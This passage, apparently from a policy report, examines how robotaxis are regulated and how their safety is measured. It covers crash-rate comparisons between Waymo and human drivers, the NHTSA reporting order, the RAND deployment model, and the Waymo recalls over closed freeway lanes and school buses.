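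The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised a related problem with the draft EU rules. A car approved in one country may have to obey different traffic laws in another, and ETSC considers an audit insufficient evidence that it will obey them. It wants assessors to test the car on real roads in each country the approval covers and to check that the car detects when it crosses a border. The earlier finding that a driving network could pass in one room and fail in another supports this demand.

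The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 separates technical approval of a vehicle from the government's later decision on whether to authorise it as self-driving. The government must publish safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for safer roads overall. After authorisation, it must monitor how the vehicles perform, and inspectors can investigate incidents. The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold or falsify important safety information, and senior managers can be liable. These offences address the weakest point of a safety case, the assessor's dependence on the developer's honesty. The system is still untested, because the government has been planning to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

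China helped draft the UN rules and then went further in its mandatory standard of August 2026. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) had reported that the national standard would build on the global regulation, with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 and more training and information for users. China's representative in Geneva described the plan similarly. More detail should make different companies' cars easier to compare, but it also gives developers more fixed targets to tune their software to. Outsiders would learn much more if China published the test results as well as the requirements.

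In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards. These mainly concern equipment and crash protection, and none covers how an automated driving system must drive. In March, for example, NHTSA (2026) proposed dropping the required gear display in automated cars that have no manual controls. The change is sensible, but a car can comply with every such rule and still turn left in front of a bus. The agency's main power comes later, when it can investigate a defect and order a recall if the risk is unreasonable.

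This system lets companies improve their cars quickly and avoids delaying a technology that may save lives. Its weakness is that a defect may be discovered through an injury, and investigators depend on the crash reports they receive. Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, partly because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. If Congress removed the states' powers before the agency had built up its own, the country could lose the only approval that some robotaxis now need before carrying passengers.

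In California, that approval comes from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission authorises passenger service. Both agencies rely heavily on information from the company. But a company has to progress through the permit stages, and the department can restrict or suspend a permit without waiting for a federal recall, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in November 2026.

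## How accurately road safety can be measured now

Regulators need accurate crash records to monitor robotaxis in service, and these records have improved a great deal since RAND's 2016 calculations. They now support a strong conclusion about how often Waymo's cars injure people, but not yet about how often they kill people. They support almost no conclusions about any other American operator.

### Building a crash rate

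A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. Comparing a fleet with human drivers therefore requires two crash counts and two mileages, and an error in any of the four distorts the result.

The largest errors come from deciding what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, American robotaxi companies had to report any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, any damage or injury. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if someone is injured or the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. *Rise of the machines*, a study for the IIHS (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counts 372 reported crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars on public roads from July 2021 to December 2024, in about 50 million miles. That rate of 7.4 per million miles is 83% above the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the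 researchers judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 64 of the 372 to the police, which puts Waymo 68% below the human rate. Counting only the 25 clearest cases would put it 88% below.

Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should. On its safety record page, Waymo cites federal estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage crashes are never reported to the police, though elsewhere on the page it gives the second figure as 69.7%. To account for the missing injury crashes, an analyst can divide the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. But the 32% is a national estimate, and reporting habits vary by city.

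Another common mistake is to compare a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes, many of which involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 250 crashes in 100 million miles, or 2.5 per million, with one robotaxi in each. The fleet looks about a third worse than human drivers if its rate is compared with the national rate of crashes, and about a quarter better if it is compared with the rate of crashed vehicles.

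A robotaxi fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, rather than the number of crashes per mile, because human mileage includes both cars in a collision while a fleet's mileage includes only its own. Waymo gives the example of two people who each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, so a robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is doing no worse than they are.

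Location matters too, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco would look worse against a national average even if it drove just as well. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so an analyst also has to match road types.

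Human mileage is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. In the federal figures that Teoh and colleagues used, driving in Phoenix fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while the number of crashes hardly changed, so the human crash rate rose by 22%. In San Francisco, mileage rose and the crash rate fell by 25%. Drivers in the two cities are unlikely to have changed so much in a year. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, but found that it did not alter their overall conclusions.

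### Waymo's own comparison

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the vehicle. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes with the estimated number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows below are approximate totals calculated from the published differences between the two.

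| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

The gap between the three serious crashes observed and the 58 expected is too wide for chance to explain, even though three is a small number. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer about 2.5% of the time, so 8.8 is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. That upper end is still 85% below the expected number.

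A more realistic worry is that some serious crashes are missing. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report rates it as incapacitating or fatal, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one of the company's federal reports from June 2026. An SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. That crash belongs in Waymo's total only if the police rated the injuries as incapacitating or fatal. Even if ten such cases were missing, the total would be 13, the upper limit would be about 22, and Waymo would still be at least 62% below the benchmark.

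For injuries of any severity, assumptions add more uncertainty to the estimated reduction than chance does. With 183 crashes, the confidence interval runs from about 79% to 85%, but leaving out the correction for unreported human crashes would lower the estimate to 74%. The interval reflects only chance, so it understates the uncertainty. Still, the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to be no safer than the average driver.

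Many of Waymo's cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the result, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did. The cars are also newer than average. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. It compared 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with driving by people in recent models. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

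These comparisons count crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined company reports of 78 driverless crashes with an injury or airbag deployment, from August 2025 to March 2026. Based on Waymo's descriptions, it found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and that Waymo's own mistakes were almost always excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A car that stops without good reason can share responsibility for being hit from behind.

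The human benchmark leaves out freeways, which is fair to a service that has driven mostly on city streets. The results therefore provide no evidence about freeway driving, which California barred Waymo from in November 2026.

### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports to the federal regulator from all companies running Level 4 vehicles. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control, or without a real crash, such as a parking gate coming down on a car, and two more that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They ignored the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

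The researchers answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which Waymo had 89, including 64 in driverless operation. These judgements are subjective, but the researchers could check them roughly against the reports that mentioned police involvement. Those reports made up 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, or about 180 crashes altogether. The total of 159 therefore looks reasonable, even if some individual judgements were wrong.

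| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

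The overall reduction has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The Austin result is almost uninformative because it rests on only two Waymo crashes, compared with 1.9 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. The data are compatible with anything from an 87% reduction to a rate 3.7 times the human one. Waymo has since driven another 20 million miles in Austin and reports an injury crash rate there 84% below the benchmark.

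Small numbers also limit the comparisons by type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on two crashes. They had three collisions with cyclists, 19% above the human rate, with a confidence interval from 62% below that rate to 3.7 times it. Waymo's longer record is better evidence about cyclists, with nine injury crashes where 65 were expected.

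### Why the two results differ

The institute's 68% figure includes minor crashes, while Waymo's 95% figure covers only serious injuries and deaths. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. To correct for unreported crashes, Waymo raises the human count, while the institute removes from Waymo's count the crashes that people would probably not have reported. If either correction were badly wrong, the two injury-crash results would probably be further apart.

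The institute's human injury rates, raised to allow for unreported crashes, are very close to Waymo's benchmarks in Phoenix (1.96 against 1.95 per million miles) and Los Angeles (2.54 against 2.49), but far lower in San Francisco (1.87 against 6.71). For San Francisco, the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, because federal mileage figures cover that area. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which are usually denser and have more crashes.

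Waymo's approach is the better match in principle, since its cars do drive in those districts, but the choice of crash rate affects the result considerably. With the institute's San Francisco rate, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%.

The institute's 35% for San Francisco is probably too low, for a different reason. According to the release notes for Waymo's data (Waymo, 2025), California police records systematically miss crashes that cause only property damage. In the institute's figures, injury crashes made up 53% of the human total in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco went unrecorded. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, although Waymo had only five such crashes there.

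### How independent the institute's study is

The study is an independent analysis of evidence that Waymo largely supplied. The researchers chose their own method, obtained the human data from state and federal agencies, and judged each Waymo crash themselves. Insurers, not robotaxi companies, fund their institute. But the crash descriptions came from the companies, and the mileage came from a paper by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo staff on a published checklist for such studies.

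False mileage could explain the whole difference only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles and reported 50 million. An exaggeration that large would be hard to hide from state regulators, who also receive data on its rides. Missing crashes are harder to rule out, but Waymo would have had to omit about 140 police-reportable crashes, many of which would have involved another driver, an insurer or the police. Smaller errors in either number could go unnoticed, and would change the size of the reduction but not its direction.

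Both measurements compare Waymo with the average driver, so neither shows whether it meets the UN's stricter standard of a "competent and careful" driver. Investigators often know whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody can directly calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because the number of miles they drive is unknown.

### What the record shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for any Level 4 vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes for its longer record, but it includes them in its count of serious crashes. At most three of its crashes by June 2026 were therefore fatal, unless Waymo is still missing a police report.

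In the institute's data, human drivers in the four areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

| Fatal crashes Waymo actually had | Chance of having so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
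| 3 | 15% |

Zero or one fatal crash would be good evidence that Waymo's rate is below the human one. Two or three would be only suggestive, although even three is half the number expected at the human rate. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths, but it could still publish the count so that outsiders could see which row of the table applies.

The national death rate is a poor substitute for the local one because it counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes freeways and rural roads where Waymo did not drive. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, one would expect only 2.8 deaths over Waymo's distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of causing none.

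### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA collects the federal crash data under an order it first issued in 2021 to help it find defects. Companies named in the order must report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. For automated driving systems, companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. They report less serious crashes monthly, and only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or it struck another vehicle or object.

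The 2025 change removed many trivial reports and duplicates, but it also made the reporting of minor crashes depend on which vehicle hit the other. If a robotaxi bumps into a van, causing $600 of damage and no injuries, the company must report it, but it does not have to if the van bumps into the stopped robotaxi and causes the same damage. This makes sense for finding defects, since the regulator is more interested in what the robotaxi hit. But no human crash data follow the same rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers. The loss is modest, because that was already the least reliable of its benchmarks, and the change should not affect the figures for injuries and airbags.

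Companies still do not have to report their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the 41 possibly police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues found for driverless Cruise cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also lets companies ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out which version was running when a car crashed, which they would need to know to judge whether an update had made the car more dangerous.

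A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but argued in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amendment does little about underreporting by companies. The order runs for three years and will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

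David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, considers Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says the crash data are too poor to monitor safety continuously if driverless fleets expand widely. His own institute's study, published in July 2026, covered crashes only up to December 2024, and Waymo drove about four-fifths of its 271.3 million miles after that. Reading every crash description by hand will take even longer as fleets grow.

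Waymo's regular updates partly fill the gap, and anyone can download the data behind them. But they depend on one company continuing to publish its mileage voluntarily. If a less careful competitor expanded to thousands of cars, NHTSA would receive its crash reports but might not be able to tell from those reports whether its cars were crashing more often per mile than human drivers or just driving more.

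### Changes that would improve accuracy

In April 2026 the IIHS (2026) sent NHTSA several recommendations, the most important of which is to require every company to report its mileage each month by location. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors for the first time, and the companies already have the data. Teoh and colleagues would also separate driverless miles from supervised ones. A breakdown by road type and software release would also be useful, and NHTSA could check a sample of the figures against odometers.

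Several of the other recommendations would mainly save time, allowing researchers to produce results soon after each data release. They include keeping one up-to-date record per crash, recording the type of damage in standard categories, and stating whether the automation was on immediately before the impact instead of at some point in the previous 30 seconds. The institute also wants NHTSA to stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions and to use the injury scale that police use, which would make serious injuries easier to compare.

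More reporting takes more work, but the IIHS points out that a reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers would reduce the number of reports, and that companies could use a shorter form for minor crashes. States could help by recording the exact location of every crash of a human-driven vehicle. The human benchmark would still be somewhat uncertain because people don't report every crash.

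### Near misses and hard braking

Even with perfect crash data, a regulator can detect a problem only after crashes have happened. A fleet with Waymo's crash rates that drives 15 million miles a month, roughly Waymo's pace last winter, would have about ten injury crashes a month and one serious crash every six months. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the regulator would probably notice within a month or two. If it doubled only the rate of serious crashes, there would be one every three months, and it could take years to tell the change from chance.

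Near misses are much more common, so they could give an earlier warning. If the same fleet had one near miss per 10,000 miles (an invented figure), it would have 1,500 a month. A count of that size typically varies by about 39 by chance, so a 10% increase, or 150 more near misses, would be detectable within a month.

It is hard to know whether more near misses mean more crashes. Hard braking is easy to record but ambiguous. A car may brake hard because it detected a cyclist too late, because a child ran out and it responded correctly, or because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. In the Michigan tests, Autoware often hit pedestrians after braking too gently or not at all, so a monitor that counted only hard braking could have rated it as a smooth and careful driver. A company could also improve its score by making its cars brake less, which could cause more crashes.

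A better measure would include what happens to other people, such as how often the robotaxi and another road user come within a second of colliding, or how often a driver behind has to brake hard. Counting these events would reveal failures to react as well as needless stops. Every company would have to use the same definitions, and the regulator would need a sample of the recordings to check whether the software had missed any events.

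Researchers could also test whether near misses predict injury crashes by checking whether cities and software releases with more near misses per mile also have more injury crashes per mile. Waymo's 183 injury crashes may be enough for a first test, although its three serious ones are not. But the crash-reporting order does not cover near misses, so outsiders have no fleet-wide data on them. A planned NHTSA rulemaking, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, may eventually change this. It would seek public comment on how to assess automated driving systems and would identify metrics that predict safety outcomes as well as track them. Until then, a city could gather a little evidence itself by filming a few busy junctions and comparing how closely robotaxis and human drivers pass pedestrians.

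## Relying on imperfect tools in the meantime

Regulators have to decide whether to allow robotaxis before anyone can measure their safety properly. The argument for allowing them now is that many people die in ordinary crashes, and more people will die during a delay if driverless cars are safer. The evidence so far makes it likely that they are. If a particular car or release turns out not to be safer, regulators can catch the mistake and reverse it.

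Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who puts US road deaths at more than 39,000 in a year. That toll is a reason to make roads safer by any effective means, not only by automation. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine an automated fleet with 10% fewer deaths than average cars, entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking. Its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. A city that compared the fleet with average cars would credit automation with saving lives, even though human drivers with emergency braking would have saved more. Emergency braking alone is unlikely to explain Waymo's results, because its cars also had far fewer insurance claims than recent models driven by people.

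The harm from delay depends on how people would travel instead. Waymo (2026) said in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week and preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Its June figures give almost the same result. At that rate, stopping the whole service for three months would lead to about ten more serious-injury crashes if average human drivers drove the same miles. Some passengers would take a train or stay at home, so the actual increase would probably be smaller.

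Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that cheap robotaxi rides could also increase the total amount of driving. If a fleet is 20% safer per mile but leads to 25% more driving, total harm stays the same. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, driving would have to increase more than fivefold to cancel the benefit.

The claim that the cars are safer is well supported only for injuries in Waymo's city driving. The argument can therefore justify using a particular service in conditions like those it has already driven in, but not driverless cars in general.

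Both sides compare robotaxis to drug trials. The neurosurgeon says that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Schneier on Security also quotes a co-author of a forthcoming book on driving, who says that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths. That comparison leaves out the control group. Patients die in many successful trials, and the trial tests whether fewer die with the drug than without it. The neurosurgeon's comparison leaves out that researchers normally set the rules for ending a trial in advance, that the drug doesn't change every few weeks, and that the patients have agreed to take part.

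### The RAND model of early deployment

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report by Kalra and Groves (2017). It compares allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
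|---|---|---|
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect (about 90% better) |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saves 520,000 more lives than waiting in this scenario. The early cars are much less safe at first than the late cars, but they improve to about 90% better than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late cars go on sale. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and waiting never saved lives in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that early introduction also saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions".

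Very little of this benefit comes from the first cars. If cars that are 10% safer drive 1% of all miles in a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, they prevent about 37 deaths a year. The hundreds of thousands of prevented deaths come later, because the cars become much safer and more widespread sooner than they otherwise would. The result therefore depends on whether early deployment speeds up those improvements.

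The model cannot settle that question. Its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), explains that users choose how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, and whether older cars can receive upgrades. Users also choose how much people drive and how the safety of ordinary cars changes. The model then calculates the resulting deaths. Agreement across 500 scenarios shows that the conclusion holds for a wide range of inputs, but all 500 could share a mistaken assumption.

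Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that self-driving cars would improve rapidly without widespread deployment. Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt this. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers while driving less than 0.01% of American miles, although they learned on public roads and their death rate may not have fallen by as much. Still, a rule requiring a 75% improvement might have delayed Waymo's commercial service by much less than the 20 years in RAND's example.

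The lower threshold is also much harder to check. It would take roughly 50 billion miles to show that a fleet's death rate is 10% below the human rate, using the method from Kalra and Paddock's RAND study. If the fleet is really 80% better than human drivers, about 600 million miles would probably be enough to show that it is better. A regulator who allows cars that are "10% safer" is therefore relying on a forecast, and if it is slightly too optimistic, the cars may be more dangerous than human drivers.

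Kalra herself thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. Cruise's history makes this a reasonable concern, although the company's failure to disclose the dragging caused much of the damage. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said that this had not influenced the report.

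### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

The RAND comparison counts total deaths but does not consider who dies. Koopman and Widen object that people on the road today may bear extra risk so that others will be safer in future. If a city accepts five additional deaths this year because the lessons may prevent fifty in the 2040s, the people who die get nothing in return. The lessons may also turn out to prevent only ten deaths, or none.

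This objection is strongest against cars that are at first more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet that already reduces crashes doesn't require the same sacrifice, but it could still shift risk onto others, such as cyclists. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's concern about this. Waymo's figures show large reductions in injuries to cyclists and pedestrians, with no sign of a shift in risk onto either group. Nobody publishes similar figures for road workers or for children getting on school buses.

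Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots". In a deliberately extreme example, automated cars cut annual American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject that outcome and wants regulators to set several minimum standards instead of one overall figure. A car would have to be at least as safe as human drivers overall, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, and obey traffic rules unless it had a good reason not to.

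A strict minimum standard can lead to more deaths. In the extreme example, banning the cars would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Regulators rarely face that choice, because they can usually restrict the dangerous behaviour and leave the rest of the service running. For instance, they could keep the cars away from schools at certain hours until the company had fixed the fault. Minimum standards are easiest to defend when they lead to narrow restrictions like this.

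Consent is a separate problem. According to *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), a road user's exposure to risk should take account of vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. A worker repairing a freeway, unlike a robotaxi passenger, hasn't chosen to be near the vehicle. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) reports comments that San Francisco residents sent to the state regulator, including one that companies were using the city as a laboratory and that "we effectively become their lab rats". People who write to regulators are not a representative sample, but whether the complaint is valid doesn't depend on how many people share it.

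Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, so requiring everybody's consent would rule out human driving too. In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) propose a more practical standard from emergency medicine. An unconscious patient can't agree to join a study, so American rules let a review board approve some emergency research if the researchers consult the local community and publish the results. Approval by a public authority can play a similar role for automated cars. Goedicke and colleagues add that the authority must have good information, which is one reason they would require companies to share data. By this standard, San Francisco's consent to Cruise was defective while officials did not know about the dragging.

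### How soon a bad release would show

Whether regulators can catch a mistake in time depends mainly on how common the resulting harm is. Suppose a new release doubles the rate of some type of crash. Let m be the number of such crashes expected from the old release over the same distance. The actual count would typically differ from m by about √m by chance. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, a regulator should act only if the count exceeds m + 1.64√m.

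With the new release, the average count is 2m, and chance moves it by about √(2m). For an 80% chance of an alarm, 2m has to be above the threshold by 0.84√(2m), which gives

m = 1.64√m + 0.84√(2m)

Dividing by √m gives √m = 1.64 + 1.19 = 2.83, so m is about 8. The fleet must therefore drive far enough that the old release would have had about eight crashes. The table uses Waymo's record to June 2026 and a pace of 4 million miles a week.

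| Type of crash | Waymo's rate | Distance for eight crashes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | One per 1.48 million miles | 11.9 million miles | 3 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | One per 90 million miles | 723 million miles | 3.5 years |

An exact calculation, which allows for the uneven distribution of small counts, gives a requirement of about nine crashes instead of eight. That raises the second detection time to almost four years. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the old rate of serious crashes as known, although that rate is based on only three crashes. A much worse release would be easier to detect. If it made serious crashes ten times as common, the regulator would have an 80% chance of noticing within about seven weeks.

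With five times as many cars, people could detect a doubled rate of serious crashes in about eight months instead of 3.5 years, but about 16 serious crashes would still happen first, eight more than with the old release. Companies also update their software far more often than every 3.5 years, so such a release would probably be out of use before anyone could detect the change from crash counts.

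"Caught and reversed" therefore fairly describes what can happen with common injuries, if the regulator gets the data promptly. For rare and serious harm, somebody has to notice the dangerous behaviour before it causes enough crashes to count. Two recent Waymo cases show how well this works.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's freeway service covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on May 18, 2026, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo paused freeway rides that month. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* recounts that the company filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and that it later resumed service.

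The problem continued after the corrective steps. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice that lists at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three of its cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. In another November incident, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

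California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on November 11 after finding that the cars' repeated entries into construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applied to both the deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other states too, but kept running on city streets and testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The company said there were no injuries or collisions when three of its cars drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame.

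On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, all of Waymo's driverless cars, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). At the end of November the company still had no final fix for the closed-lane problem (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026). The department has not said when the cars may return. It first wants evidence that they can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

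This case supports the claim that regulators can reverse a mistake. California acted before anyone was hurt, and it restricted only the type of driving that had caused the concern. But Waymo had resumed service after the first recall without solving the problem, and the state stepped in only after about six weeks of new incidents.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether the November 6 update failed. Potter dates the Route 101 entry to November 5, the day before the update, while the recall notice dates an entry by three cars to a few days after it. The notice is probably the better evidence, because it comes from the company's own report to the regulator. Hale's total of 11 entries also matches eight before the update and three after. But the three cars may not have had the new software yet, since Waymo can take more than a week to update its whole fleet.

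Checking the next fix will also take time. Eleven entries in about 40 days is one every three or four days. By the bound for a clean record, it would take 11 days of normal service without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the fix had reduced the rate at all, and almost four months to show a tenfold reduction. These times assume that the cars meet as many closures as before and that entries are independent, which they were not when three cars drove into the same closure.

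Regulators can get this evidence without exposing road workers to driverless cars for four months. Waymo's specialists are already driving past closures, and its logs could show where the software would have steered if they had not intervened. An outside tester could also set out cones in randomly chosen layouts on a track.

### Stopped school buses

In the earlier case, a new release introduced the fault by changing one part of the software in a way that made an older feature dangerous. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the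 bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, shortly after the company deployed the release widely. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated the fleet between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions. Waymo decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles only on December 2, when every car already had the new software.

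The violations continued after the update. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another on December 1, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* says the Austin school district had counted at least five since the update. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January. Waymo maintained that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task.

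Both could be right, as a later incident shows. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the federal accident investigator's preliminary findings. On January 12 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

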